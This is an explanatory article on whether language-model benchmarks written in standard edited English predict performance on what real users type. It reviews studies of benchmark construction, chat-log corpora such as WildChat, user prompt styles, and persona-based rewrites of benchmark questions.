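# External validity of language model benchmarks written in one standard register

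## What a benchmark score is supposed to say about real users

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. They collect a few hundred or a few thousand questions with known answers, send each one to the model as a prompt, and publish the percentage it answers correctly. Developers quote these percentages when they release a model, and public tables called leaderboards rank models by score. According to *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), leaderboards are meant to inform decisions about deployment, which depend on how a model performs on material outside the test.

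Outside benchmarks, much of the text a language model receives is typed by ordinary people, who write on phones, in a hurry, in the English of Lagos or Glasgow, or in a second language. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) criticize the best-known benchmarks for keeping to a single standardized style. External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the conditions in which it was measured. Here, the question is whether a score on edited prose predicts performance on what people type.

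### How benchmark questions come to be written

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, take a benchmark apart into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. They illustrate this with GSM8K, a widely used set of school arithmetic problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the stored answer. Annotators wrote the problems for the purpose, starting from a varied set of seed prompts, and human annotators tested the set before its release. An invented problem in the same manner:

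> A bakery sells muffins in boxes of six. Maria needs 45 muffins for a meeting and already has nine. How many boxes must she buy?

Other benchmarks take over questions from human exams. MedQA, for instance, consists of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Again an invented item in that style:

> A 34-year-old woman comes to the clinic with two days of burning on urination and one day of fever and right flank pain. Her temperature is 38.9 °C, and her right flank is tender. Which of the following is the most likely diagnosis? (A) Cystitis (B) Pyelonephritis (C) Kidney stone (D) Appendicitis

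And this is what a person with the same kidney infection might send to a chatbot:

> burns when i pee since tues and now my back is killing me and im freezing. is that bad

Spelling is the smallest difference between the patient's message and a benchmark question. She gives no temperature, perhaps because she owns no thermometer, and no list of options. She also asks, indirectly, whether she should worry rather than what disease she has. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) reports that public prompts are becoming more indirect, implicit and fragmentary.

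The conditions of an exam shape its questions. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bars calculators and therefore uses numbers that are easy to handle on paper. A model's score on AIME would not predict its performance on larger numbers. Exam conditions probably affect wording too. Candidates usually cannot ask what a question means, so exam writers have good reason to remove ambiguity beforehand, but nobody does this for the questions chatbot users type.

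### Register, dialect and surface noise

A register is the way people use language in a particular kind of situation, such as an exam paper, a work email or a text to a friend. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) follows the linguists Douglas Biber and Susan Conrad in relating register to a text's purpose, audience, mode (speech or writing) and circumstances of production. A dialect is a community's variety of a language, with its own regular grammar and vocabulary. Surface noise means typing errors, odd spacing and similar accidents that follow no grammar. Here is the muffin problem in four wordings, beginning with Standard American English (SAE), the edited variety that most studies in this area use as their baseline.

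| Wording | The request |
|---|---|
| SAE, exam register | A bakery sells muffins in boxes of six. Maria needs 45 muffins for a meeting and already has nine. How many boxes must she buy? |
| Informal register | maria needs 45 muffins for a meeting, has 9 already. bakery does boxes of 6, how many boxes does she get |
| Dialect (African American English) | Maria need 45 muffins for a meeting and she ain't got but nine. The bakery be selling them in boxes of six. How many boxes she gotta buy? |
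| Surface noise | A bakrey sells muffins in boxes of six.Maria needs 45 mufins for a meeitng and already has  nine. How many boxes must she buy? |

The answer is six boxes in all four versions. Each of the other three versions is a meaning-preserving rewrite of the SAE one, which changes the wording but not the correct answer or the information needed to reach it. Real messages often mix all three kinds of departure, but it helps to distinguish them. In the dialect version, "be selling" follows a grammatical rule. It marks a habitual action, which SAE has to mark with an adverb such as "usually", and a model needs to have learned that rule to read the sentence properly. "Bakrey" is a misspelling, so a model only has to recover the intended word. People also change register many times a day while their dialect stays much the same, so a model that handles a dialect badly repeatedly fails the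 same people.

### External validity and construct validity

External validity is related to construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. *LLVM-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can fix reported faults in LLVM, a large compiler project, discusses both. On external validity, it considers whether its findings generalize, and cites its use of real fault reports and accepted fixes and its testing of several models and agents. On construct validity, it considers whether its metrics capture fault-fixing. A proposed fix may apply cleanly but not compile, or compile but leave the fault in place, so the paper counts each of these outcomes separately.

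A benchmark can fail to measure what it is meant to measure, regardless of who uses the model. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. The models' ranking by accuracy on BBQ, which its makers present as a measure of social bias, was closer to their rankings on the reasoning benchmarks than to those on the other bias benchmarks. This suggests that BBQ accuracy measures reasoning.

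Register affects both construct validity and external validity. If a model's score falls when someone rewords the muffin problem, the test was partly measuring ease with exam prose, which is a problem of construct validity. The score also fails to carry over to people who write differently, which is a problem of external validity. If the test's makers had claimed only to measure "solving arithmetic problems in edited English", the construct problem would disappear, but the external problem would be just as large. Usage varies, and Bean and colleagues treat a test's relevance to real-world settings as one aspect of construct validity.

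### Four sources of difference

Write $s(m,x)$ for the mark that model $m$ earns on prompt $x$: in the simplest case, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A benchmark with $n$ prompts yields the average

$$B(m)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s(m,x_i).$$

Someone about to put the model in front of users wants a different average, taken over what those users send:

$$U(m)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{users}}\,[s(m,x)].$$

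*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives conditions under which an average like $B$ can estimate an expected score. The test data must be independent of the models, the items must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them. Under these conditions, $B$ approaches the expected score on that distribution by the law of large numbers. Users' messages come from a different distribution, so adding more items of the same kind makes $B$ a more precise estimate of the expected score on the benchmark's distribution, but not of the expected score on users' messages. The paper calls the step from one benchmark to other relevant ones extrapolation, and this step needs its own evidence.

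For wording in particular, Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, describe what goes wrong. They picture each item as the result of two draws. The author of a benchmark draws a question from the space of tasks, and then a phrasing from all the natural ways of putting that question. In practice the second draw hardly happens: each question gets one hand-designed phrasing, and the same people or the same pipeline produce all of them. In slightly simplified notation, the mark on item $i$ is

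$$\phi_i = \theta_i + w_i + \epsilon_i,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's underlying performance on the question, $w_i$ the shift due to the phrasing and $\epsilon_i$ random error. Over many items the random errors cancel. The shifts $w_i$ would cancel too if the phrasings were a fair sample of natural ones. If exam prose happens to suit the model, $w_i$ is mostly positive, and its average stays in the score however many items there are.

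Wording is one of four things that change between a benchmark and real use.

- Which tasks people bring. *Position: Societal Impacts Research Requires Benchmarks for Creative Composition Tasks* draws on 2 million user prompts and finds that help with everyday writing, such as emails and social media posts, is among the most common uses, while existing benchmarks match it poorly.
- What information they supply. The patient with the kidney infection left out her temperature.
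- How they word it.
- Whether the exchange continues. A chatbot can ask about fever, and a user can object that the answer missed the point. A benchmark item usually ends with the model's one reply.

Let $Q$ be the average score for a given setting of these four, in that order, with $b$ for "as in the benchmark" and $u$ for "as with users". Then, leaving sampling error aside, $B=Q(b,b,b,b)$ and $U=Q(u,u,u,u)$, and the difference splits into

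$$
\begin{aligned}
B-U ={}& [Q(b,b,b,b)-Q(u,b,b,b)] && \text{tasks}\\
&+[Q(u,b,b,b)-Q(u,u,b,b)] && \text{information}\\
&+[Q(u,u,b,b)-Q(u,u,u,b)] && \text{wording}\\
&+[Q(u,u,u,b)-Q(u,u,u,u)] && \text{continued exchange.}
\end{aligned}
$$

Only the wording line concerns register. It is a register gap, which is a model's score on standard wording minus its score on the same tasks in another wording. The name is loose, since the other wording may also differ in dialect or noise. Suppose a model scores 80 on a benchmark, 72 on users' own tasks written up in full and in standard English, 63 when the facts that users omit are missing, 60 when the tasks are also in users' own words, and 68 when users can also reply. The total shortfall is 12 points, of which wording accounts for 3. An analyst who compared the benchmark with chat logs and blamed informal writing for the whole difference would overstate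 its effect fourfold.

The split has two weaknesses. First, the size of each part depends on the order of the changes. Experimenters who reword benchmark questions measure $Q(b,b,b,b)-Q(b,b,u,b)$, the effect of wording on exam tasks with complete information. This equals the wording line above only if wording does the same damage to users' own, less complete requests, and it may well do more or less. Second, information and wording are hard to separate. "Im freezing" is an informal way to report chills, but a rewrite that uses it in place of 38.9 °C removes a fact, and any drop in score then belongs partly to the information line.

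### Level and ranking

A published score supports two claims, one about level (this model gets 84% right) and one about ranking (this model is better than that one). A hospital deciding whether any model should answer patients' messages needs to know the level, while a company choosing which of two products to buy needs only the ranking.

A benchmark can be wrong about how well models perform for real users, about how they rank, or both. It gives the wrong level for a model whenever users' wording changes the model's average score. It ranks two models wrongly only when that change differs between them by more than the gap between their benchmark scores. If two models score 84 and 78 on a benchmark and each loses ten points on users' wording, the benchmark overstates both levels by ten points but ranks the models correctly. If they score 84 and 83 on the benchmark but 83 and 84 on users' wording,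 the ranking is wrong even though each score is off by only one point.

In other fields of testing, rankings have been much more stable than scores. The standard example is from image recognition. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, by following the original collection method. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, but the rankings stayed intact. In one version of the new set, none of the thirteen leading models moved by more than one place.

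In work on language, *Benchmark Transparency* (2024) likewise reports that the make-up of the test data affected rankings less than absolute performance. *AcuityBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge the urgency of medical cases, reports results with one source of cases removed at a time. Individual scores moved by up to 13.5 percentage points, while the order of the models stayed broadly similar. The paper also notes that its pooled accuracy describes the mixture of cases it released, not the patients of any real deployment.

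In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) re-scored models on items that gave no family of models an unexpected advantage. The new rankings agreed closely with the old, with correlations between 0.900 and 0.948, where 1 means an identical order, but nearly tied models could change places. Zheng and Yang would not trust a lead of less than one point without evidence that it holds when the items change.

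*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compares model rankings on two related mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA. The rankings matched much better after each model had adapted to the task before the test, so part of the original order reflected familiarity with the type of test. If models also differ in their familiarity with exam prose, changing the questions to users' wording could reorder them too. The studies described here changed photographs, the mixture of items or the task, but none changed the register. They make it reasonable to expect that rankings will survive rewording better than absolute scores do, but this still needs to be tested.

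### What reviewers of benchmarks have recorded

Bean and colleagues reviewed how researchers build benchmarks. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and screening by a language model narrowed them to 522. A team of 29 experts then selected 445 and coded them with a 21-item questionnaire. In a sample of 46 papers that two people coded, agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

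Many benchmarks take their test questions from several sources, so the following percentages overlap. Of the papers, 43.3% used new items that their authors wrote by hand, 42.6% reused an existing benchmark, 38.2% drew on human exams or other existing material, and 31.2% used items written by a language model. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 17.1% drew any items at random from a defined space of tasks, the kind of sampling that would let readers generalise from a score to that space. Exact matching was at least part of the scoring in 81.3% of the papers, which favours tasks with one short correct answer over the emails and posts that people want help with.

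No question in the codebook concerned register. The closest was "would a person really use a model in this way?" Another was whether a paper compared its results with results from a more realistic setting. The article reports 31.2% for this, but that figure appears to include 119 benchmarks that the reviewers coded as realistic in themselves. Only 23 papers, about one in twenty, made the comparison. A benchmark could satisfy both questions and still consist entirely of polished English. Bean and colleagues do recommend testing models on several phrasings of the same item, and they suggest rewording as an improvement to GSM8K.

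Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, covers far more papers in less depth. An automatic classifier selected roughly the most promising 15% of 1,153,355 papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between January 2022 and August 2026. A language model then screened the abstracts and read the remaining papers in full, which left 14,767 that introduce or update a benchmark. The same model coded each paper on seven features, using overlapping categories. Wang checked 100 of the included papers by hand and confirmed that 99 met the criteria, but did not measure the accuracy of the coding, so small differences between years mean little.

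| Share of benchmark papers | Jan–Aug 2024 | Jan–Aug 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of items, tasks or starting states | 95.7% | 95.0% |
| Interaction, with feedback on the model's actions | 9.5% | 28.2% |
| Human-written or recorded real-world material | 86.3% | 79.0% |
| Model-written material | 49.5% | 51.3% |
| English the only language identified | 79.4% | 82.5% |
| Scoring against reference answers or by a formula | 72.6% | 59.6% |
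| Scoring by a model judge (a language model that marks answers) | 25.8% | 40.3% |

The growth of interaction is only partly relevant to the fourth source of difference, the continued exchange, because Wang's category includes feedback from software tools and simulated environments as well as from anyone playing a user. About half of recent benchmark papers contain some model-written material, and it is doubtful that its wording resembles what users type. Nieth and colleagues compared seven open models with human writers and speakers in five registers, from conversation to news, and the models' language differed from the human pattern in every setup they tested.

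Register is not among Wang's seven features either. "Task language" means a language such as English or Chinese. "Material origin" groups human-written text with recorded real-world text, so an exam question and a chat log message get the same label. Neither review therefore shows what share of benchmarks keeps to standard edited language. Truong and colleagues describe prominent benchmarks as resembling standardized tests or technical documentation. That description fits the exam questions and commissioned problems that fill many of them, but nobody in either project counted how many benchmarks it fits.

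## What people actually type to chatbots

Most records of what people send to chatbots belong to the companies that run the chatbots. Outside researchers have instead offered a free chatbot in exchange for the transcripts, collected conversations that users made public, or paid people to copy out their recent requests. Each method reaches different people, and the average prompt differs considerably between collections.

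### WildChat and its users

Much of this research draws on WildChat, a public corpus of 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 internet addresses. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected them between April 2023 and May 2024 through two chatbots they put on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. One ran OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the other GPT-4. Anyone could use them free and without an account after agreeing twice to the publication of the transcripts. English accounts for 53% of the exchanges, Chinese for 13% and Russian for 12%. In a sample of 1,000 conversations, 62% of the opening prompts asked for help with writing, and only 6% concerned mathematics.

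An exam board would reject many of the prompts. One reads "buying a car from a junkyard that hasnt ran since 1975" and contains no question. One user asks in Chinese how to write a paper's "introduction", using the English word. Another asks whether a Chinese phrase is a compliment, and in the next message asks for the equation of a circle.

WildChat is still a poor sample of the public. Zhao and colleagues expect that most of its users work in or around IT, since such people visit Hugging Face. Links on Reddit also brought in particular communities. Anonymity probably attracted people with something to hide, since 10% of user messages were flagged as toxic by at least one of two automatic filters.

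In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared a later, larger release of WildChat with 2024 conversations from a mainstream product, Microsoft's Bing Copilot, including the histories of 11,905 users. Among people active on ten days or fewer, programming made up 14.5% of WildChat conversations and 5.1% of Copilot ones. For creative writing, the shares were 21.6% and 3.5%. WildChat's users resembled Copilot's heaviest users more than its occasional ones in both tasks and subjects. The later WildChat data also contain large batches of prompts built on identical templates, which appear to come from software. Hicke and Tomlinson warn against using the corpus to represent the average user.

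### Length and complexity

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares the prompts of two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions that people wrote for the benchmark, and WildBench has 1,024 questions from the same source as WildChat. MT-Bench prompts average 92 tokens (the word pieces that models process), and WildBench prompts average 499. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated the prompts' complexity from 1 to 5. The average was 3.85 for MT-Bench and 4.31 for WildBench.

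WildBench's makers picked its questions by hand, so they are not a random sample of what people type, and real prompts in general may not be five times as long as invented ones, or harder. Liu and colleagues also scored random WildChat prompts with a different rubric, and the average for complexity was only 0.076 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two scales are not comparable, but the low average suggests that most WildChat prompts are simple and that much of WildBench's difficulty comes from selection.

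Average message length is an unreliable measure. Zhao and colleagues report a mean of 296 tokens for WildChat's user messages, with a standard deviation of 1,609. Since lengths cannot be negative, so wide a spread means that a few enormous messages, presumably with pasted documents, pull the mean far above what most people type. The tokenizer they used also splits Russian and Chinese into more tokens than English. The mean is 70 tokens in LMSYS-Chat-1M, another corpus of a million conversations, collected from a site where people try out and compare models.

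In programming, real requests are the shorter ones. Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026), in *RealSWE*, took 718 opening requests from recorded sessions between developers and coding agents, and set them against 1,229 problem statements from two versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark that asks models to repair or extend real software. The requests averaged 1,427 characters, while the averages for four coding benchmarks ran from 1,672 to 2,776. A language model labelled the style and content of each text:

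| | Real requests | SWE-bench problems |
|---|---|---|
| Casual in tone | 87% | 6% |
| Little or nothing beyond the bare problem | 88% | 7% |

Programmers wrote the SWE-bench texts to report faults or request features on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where strangers would have to act on them. Both columns therefore contain real writing by people who work with software, and much of the difference between them probably comes from whom the writers were addressing. That difference covers two of the four sources of difference, since the chatbot requests are both more casual and less complete.

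### A survey of 1,000 users

Readers of chat logs can rarely tell who was typing. For *The AI Gap*, Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2025) asked 1,000 people about themselves, recruiting them through Prolific, a site that pays participants in online studies. All were native English speakers, and almost all lived in the UK or the US. Each person placed themselves on a ladder from 1 (worst off) to 10 (best off), and the researchers counted rungs 1 to 3 as lower class, 4 to 7 as middle and 8 to 10 as upper. Most participants in the first main round were middle class, so the researchers targeted the lower and upper classes in a second round.

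The researchers then asked participants for their last ten questions or requests to a chatbot, preferably copied from the chat history. Many people gave fewer than ten. Only those who used chatbots every day or nearly every day had to give at least five, and those who had never used one could leave the fields blank. The survey collected 6,482 prompts in total.

| | Lower | Middle | Upper | Significant difference |
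|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in words | 27.0 | 22.3 | 18.4 | Lower against upper |
| Mean concreteness (1 abstract, 5 concrete) | 2.66 | 2.63 | 2.57 | Upper against the others |
| Prompts with a greeting, "please" or thanks | 6.3% | 5.1% | 4.3% | None |
| Prompts with technical verbs such as "generate" | 3.3% | 4.2% | 4.9% | None |

Prompts from lower-class users were on average 47% longer than those from upper-class users. Bassignana and colleagues speculate that a wider vocabulary lets upper-class users say the same thing in fewer words, but they found no significant difference between the groups on their measures of vocabulary. The groups also used chatbots for different tasks, which could affect prompt length without any difference in style.

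The difference in concreteness is too small to notice in a single prompt. The researchers looked up each prompt's words in a list of 40,000 that volunteers had rated, and the lower and upper groups' averages differ by 0.09 on a scale four points wide. The paper's abstract associates greetings and thanks with lower status, but the difference was not statistically significant, and at least 93% of prompts in every group had neither. *It's How You Ask* (2026) found hedges and tag questions ("right?") in these prompts and in WildChat's.

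Bassignana and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict a writer's class from the words of a prompt, ignoring their order. It reached a macro-F1 of 39.25 out of 100, a measure of how well it finds each class's prompts without false alarms, averaged over the three classes. Always guessing the largest class scored 25.02, a low baseline because it gets zero for the other two classes. Guessing at random in proportion to the size of each class would score about 33, so the classifier found only a weak signal. That signal may come from topic rather than style. On money, for example, lower-class participants asked how to reduce debt, while upper-class participants asked how long to invest.

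Prompts from all three class groups contain nonstandard English, and this similarity is easier to see than the differences between the groups. A lower-class participant wanted a letter for a "restauraunt job", a middle-class participant wanted a plan for an "agrucultural based business", and an upper-class participant typed "What wine with red tuna belly".

The participants chose which prompts to submit, so they could skip embarrassing ones, and they earned a bonus for each additional prompt. Bassignana and colleagues acknowledge that some may have had a chatbot invent prompts for them. People who answer online surveys for money are also likely to be more comfortable with technology than the public, and the study included only people whose first language is English. Participants were asked for "questions or requests" and may therefore have left out documents they had pasted in, which would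 help explain why these prompts average around 20 words while WildChat's average hundreds of tokens.

### Writing to a person and writing to a chatbot

In *Mind the Gap*, Zhang and Yu (2025) compared messages that users sent to human agents with messages sent to chatbots built on language models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 rated every message from 1 to 5 on six traits. Politeness was 14.5% higher in messages to humans, grammatical fluency was 5.3% higher and variety of vocabulary was 1.4% higher. Informativeness, clarity and strength of emotion did not differ significantly.

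Zhang and Yu keep the data private and publish only relative differences, but a later step puts an upper limit on the absolute differences. They had Claude rewrite messages to human agents in a more polished style, and the average politeness score rose by 67.5%. The maximum score is 5, so the originals averaged at most 5/1.675, or just under 3, which suggests that even messages to humans were some way short of polished prose. If those messages were typical, messages to chatbots averaged at most 2.6, and the difference was no more than 0.4 points.

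There are two reasons for caution. Zhang and Yu do not report checking Claude's annotations against human ones. They also do not report randomly assigning users to a person or a chatbot, so the two groups may already have had different problems or temperaments.

They then tested two remedies for the mismatch. The task was to assign a user's first message to one of a fixed list of purposes. They trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on 13,000 messages to human agents, or on rewritten versions of them, and tested it on 1,357 real messages to chatbots.

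| Training messages | Test messages | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original, to human agents | As typed | Baseline |
| Terse, blunt rewrites | As typed | −2.6% |
| Polished rewrites | As typed | −1.8% |
| Originals and both kinds of rewrite | As typed | +2.9% |
| Original, to human agents | Rewritten in the style of messages to humans | −1.9% |

Training on varied styles helped, but rewriting users' messages at the time of use did not. Zhang and Yu suspect that the rewriting removed small cues to what the user wanted. They attribute the first result to variety, but the combined training set was also three times as large as the others, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. It also lacks the most important comparison here, between one model's accuracy on messages to humans and its accuracy on messages to chatbots, so it does not show how much the blunter style lowers accuracy.

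### Do users pick up the model's style?

Chatbots mostly answer in edited prose. If users gradually imitated them, the mismatch with benchmarks would shrink as a conversation went on. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, looked for such imitation in WildChat, using up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages. For a feature $t$, such as containing a negation, the convergence of speaker $B$ towards speaker $A$ is

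$$\mathrm{Conv}(B\to A,t)=P(b^t=1\mid a^t=1)-P(b^t=1),$$

where $a^t=1$ means that $A$'s message has the feature and $b^t=1$ that $B$'s reply has it. Suppose users write a negation in 20% of their replies overall, but in 28% of their replies to messages that contain one. The score is then 0.08, which is about what Blevins found for negation among English-speaking users.

| English conversations | Function words | Nouns |
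|---|---|---|
| Users towards ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| ChatGPT towards users | 0.068 | 0.442 |
| People towards each other, everyday dialogue | 0.036 | 0.132 |
| People towards each other, technical support chat | about 0.02 | about 0.10 |

Users echoed the model about as much as people echo one another. The model echoed users far more in all eight languages. Blevins then checked whether the echoing grew from turn to turn. Of 32 trends (two speakers and two kinds of word in each language), ten were statistically significant, but some of those rose and others fell. Neither trend for English-speaking users was significant.

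Blevins points out that a steady rate of echoing can still add up to growing similarity. Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026), in *Who Accommodates Whom?*, measured similarity itself in 1,319 English WildChat conversations with GPT-4o. They found that users gradually became more like the model in their use of interpersonal pronouns, but not in word categories tied to the topic. The model did most of its adapting in its first reply.

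Pronouns and nouns are a small part of register, and neither study measured spelling, punctuation or whether people write whole sentences. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) comes closer by measuring length and reading ease. Users' messages became shorter and simpler after the first one. The authors believe people take care over the opening prompt and then relax. Later messages can also rely on what has already been said. In 34 WildChat conversations that Liu and colleagues annotated by hand, 30 of the second messages praised, corrected, rephrased or questioned something from earlier in the exchange. On this evidence, users' messages do not become more like exam prose during a chat, and may well become less like it.

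Individual users do not seem to change their phrasing much over months. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, followed 7,955 WildChat users through about 140,000 sessions and separated each task from the stock phrases around it. Users settled on a small set of phrases within a handful of sessions and kept to them. In the Copilot data, Hicke and Tomlinson found that sentence length changed about three times as much across all users as within individual histories, because newcomers wrote differently from earlier users.

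*How To Do Things With Prompts* compares 1,000 publicly shared ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. Markers of politeness declined, and the largest change was a shift of 14.9 percentage points from stating the requested action to leaving it implied. Kristina Šekrst and Virna Karlić, who ran the comparison, suggest that users have learned how much a model can infer. But the study did not follow individuals, so the later prompts may come from different people. In either case, a test built from 2023 prompts can go out of date.

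### Different inputs and different accuracy

These studies leave little doubt that people's prompts differ from most benchmark questions. The prompts are more casual and often less complete, though whether they are longer or shorter depends on the collection. But conversation logs have no answer key. Nobody can grade a reply to the message about the junkyard car, for example, without knowing what the sender wanted.

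Hicke and Tomlinson came closest to measuring success in ordinary use. They had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each conversation completed the user's task. Copilot's heavier users, who wrote longer sentences, completed more of their tasks, but they also brought different tasks, so their success may not be due to better-formed prompts. The judgements were also questionable. Two human annotators agreed on only 62% of a sample, and many of the WildChat conversations judged "incomplete" had no task to complete, for instance because the user had typed only "Hi".

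The main problem, which better labels would not fix, is that wording varies together with the task, the software and the difficulty. Kim and colleagues describe this problem in benchmarks built from real coding sessions. To isolate the effect of wording, they rewrote SWE-bench problems in the style of real requests and gave models the same task in more than one form.

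## Benchmark questions rewritten by a model to sound like different people

Rewriting thousands of benchmark questions by hand is expensive, so Truong and colleagues had language models do it. They gave a model a persona, a short description of an invented person, and had it rewrite benchmark texts as that person might have written them. They then tested ten models on the rewritten benchmarks.

### From persona to test question

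The personas came from PersonaHub, a large public collection derived from web data. The researchers picked one at random and kept adding whichever description brought in the most new sequences of text, until they had 100. One is a tour guide in Minnesota, and another is a fan of the band Jethro Tull. They then made 12 variants of each by adding a single attribute:

- native language (Chinese, English or Spanish)
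- gender or sexual identity (male, female or LGBTQ+)
- education (less than high school, high school or college)
- age (teenager, adult or elderly)

This gave 1,200 personas. The researchers looked for base personas that would clash with an attribute but missed some clashes, such as a museum educator who never finished high school.

The rewritten questions came from three benchmarks. CoQA has 500 passages, each with 10 to 25 short-answer questions. CosmosQA has 5,675 multiple-choice examples about people's intentions and behaviour in everyday situations, and DS-1000 has 1,000 data-analysis tasks to solve in Python. Two open models, Gemma-3-27b and Qwen-3-32b, rewrote the text. The prompt identified the model as the persona and contained instructions to rephrase the text in its own words, keep the key information and add nothing.

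One CoQA passage is about a woman whose elderly Chinese neighbour brings her meals. The original sentences about the neighbour's daughter read, "Her daughter, Nicole, speaks fluent English. But she is now in Shanghai". The version for one of the worst-performing personas reads, "The daughter talks English good, but she's away in China right now." The rewrite changed information as well as style. It dropped Nicole's name, replaced Shanghai with China and, elsewhere in the passage, turned an iPad into a tablet.

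To catch such losses, Truong and colleagues had a model read each rewritten text with a question and its correct answer, and decide whether the text entailed the answer. They kept a rewrite if at least 75% of its answers passed. A text with three or fewer questions therefore had to pass on all of them, but a CoQA passage with 20 questions could stay in the test even if five could not be answered from it. They also tried keeping only the individual questions that passed, and found no meaningful difference in the results.

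The checkers also make mistakes. In a trial with 77 deliberately falsified CoQA answers, Qwen accepted none and Gemma accepted 13%. The main figures still rely on Gemma because it approved fewer of the actual rewrites. The two models agreed on about 85% of cases. Adding disputed rewrites back in lowered scores about 88% of the time, and the researchers conclude that their results understate the effect of style. But a disputed rewrite is one in which a checker failed to find the answer, so the answer may be missing from many of them.

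Filtering can also leave too many easy questions. The researchers therefore sorted the original prompts into ten bands by the models' average score on them, and weighted each band by its share of the original benchmark:

$$\hat\theta^{\,j}=\sum_{k=1}^{10}\frac{n_k}{n}\,\hat\theta^{\,j}_k.$$

Here $\hat\theta^{\,j}_k$ is model $j$'s average on the surviving rewrites in band $k$, and $n_k/n$ is that band's share of the original benchmark. Suppose a model scores 80 on easy questions and 40 on hard ones, on a benchmark with equal numbers of each. If only 30% of the surviving rewrites are hard, the plain average is 68, and weighting brings it back to 60.

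### Why the baseline is also a rewrite

The study has two baselines, the original text and a rewrite in Standard American English (SAE). With $O$, $S$ and $P$ for a model's score on the original, the SAE rewrite and the persona rewrite,

$$O-P=(O-S)+(S-P).$$

The term $O-S$ is the drop in score from having a model rewrite the text at all. It includes the effect of details lost in any paraphrase, and any advantage the original has because the tested model saw it in training. The term $S-P$ is the further drop from adding a persona. Only $S-P$ can reflect the effect of writing style, so the SAE rewrite is the right baseline for the persona rewrite.

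An earlier experiment had no neutral rewrite as a baseline. In *Exploring Robustness of LLMs to Paraphrasing Based on Sociodemographic Factors*, Arora, Karimi and Flek (2025) had Llama 2 rewrite 1,954 questions from SocialIQA, a test of social common sense, in styles meant to suggest an age group or gender. On the rewrites in the style of people under 20, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 57.9% to 54.6%, and that of Mistral, another small model, fell from 66.4% to 64.0%. But Mistral's accuracy also fell to 65.5% on the middle-aged versions. If we treat those versions as a makeshift neutral baseline, the under-20 style lowered Mistral's accuracy by 1.5 points instead of 2.4.

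Some of the remaining loss came from faulty rewriting. Arora and colleagues inspected the questions that the models got wrong only in the female style and found that 36% of those rewrites were invalid, mostly because Llama 2 had added information. The drops were less consistent when the prompt included two worked examples. With those examples, Llama 2 scored 64.7% on the rewrites in the middle-aged style, above its 62.4% on the originals, while Mistral still did worse on every rewritten set.

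### How large the gap is

Truong and colleagues compared the quarter of personas with the best results to the quarter with the worst. They give the average gaps as 20 percentage points on CoQA, 11 on CosmosQA and 28 on DS-1000. Their example, Qwen-3-32b, does not fit that description:

| | Higher score | Lower score | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Average gap as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
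| CoQA (similarity to the stored answer) | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 14% | 20 |
| CosmosQA (accuracy) | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 6% | 11 |
| DS-1000 (accuracy) | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 33% | 28 |

The published gaps are relative changes, according to a caption in the appendix. Reading them as percentage points would make little sense. The best score on the original DS-1000 was about 41%, and the smallest model scored about 3%, so an average loss of 28 points would have eliminated most of the models' original scores.

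For the worst personas, Qwen still answered 73% of CosmosQA questions correctly but solved a third fewer DS-1000 tasks. The DS-1000 loss is more serious, though Qwen's score there was already low. Averaged over all 1,200 personas, nearly every model did somewhat worse than on the SAE rewrites, but the drop was smaller than for the worst quarter of personas.

Larger models were not reliably more stable. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, was stable on all three tasks, while Llama-4-scout, with 109 billion, was among the most sensitive on CoQA. All ten were open models available by 2025 and weaker than the best models now in use.

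Picking the best and worst personas after seeing the results makes the gap look larger than it is. Imagine that personas made no difference, and that a model with a true accuracy of 18% answered 1,000 separate questions for each of the 1,200. Its scores would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{0.18\times0.82/1000}\approx 1.2\text{ points}.$$

The best quarter would then average about 2.5 standard deviations, or 3 points, more than the worst. Qwen's measured gap on DS-1000 is 6 points. Chance probably contributed less than 3 points in the actual study, because all personas shared the same questions and the researchers ranked them by overall performance across tasks. However, the researchers don't estimate the contribution of chance. Choosing the personas on half of the questions and measuring the gap on the other half would remove the problem.

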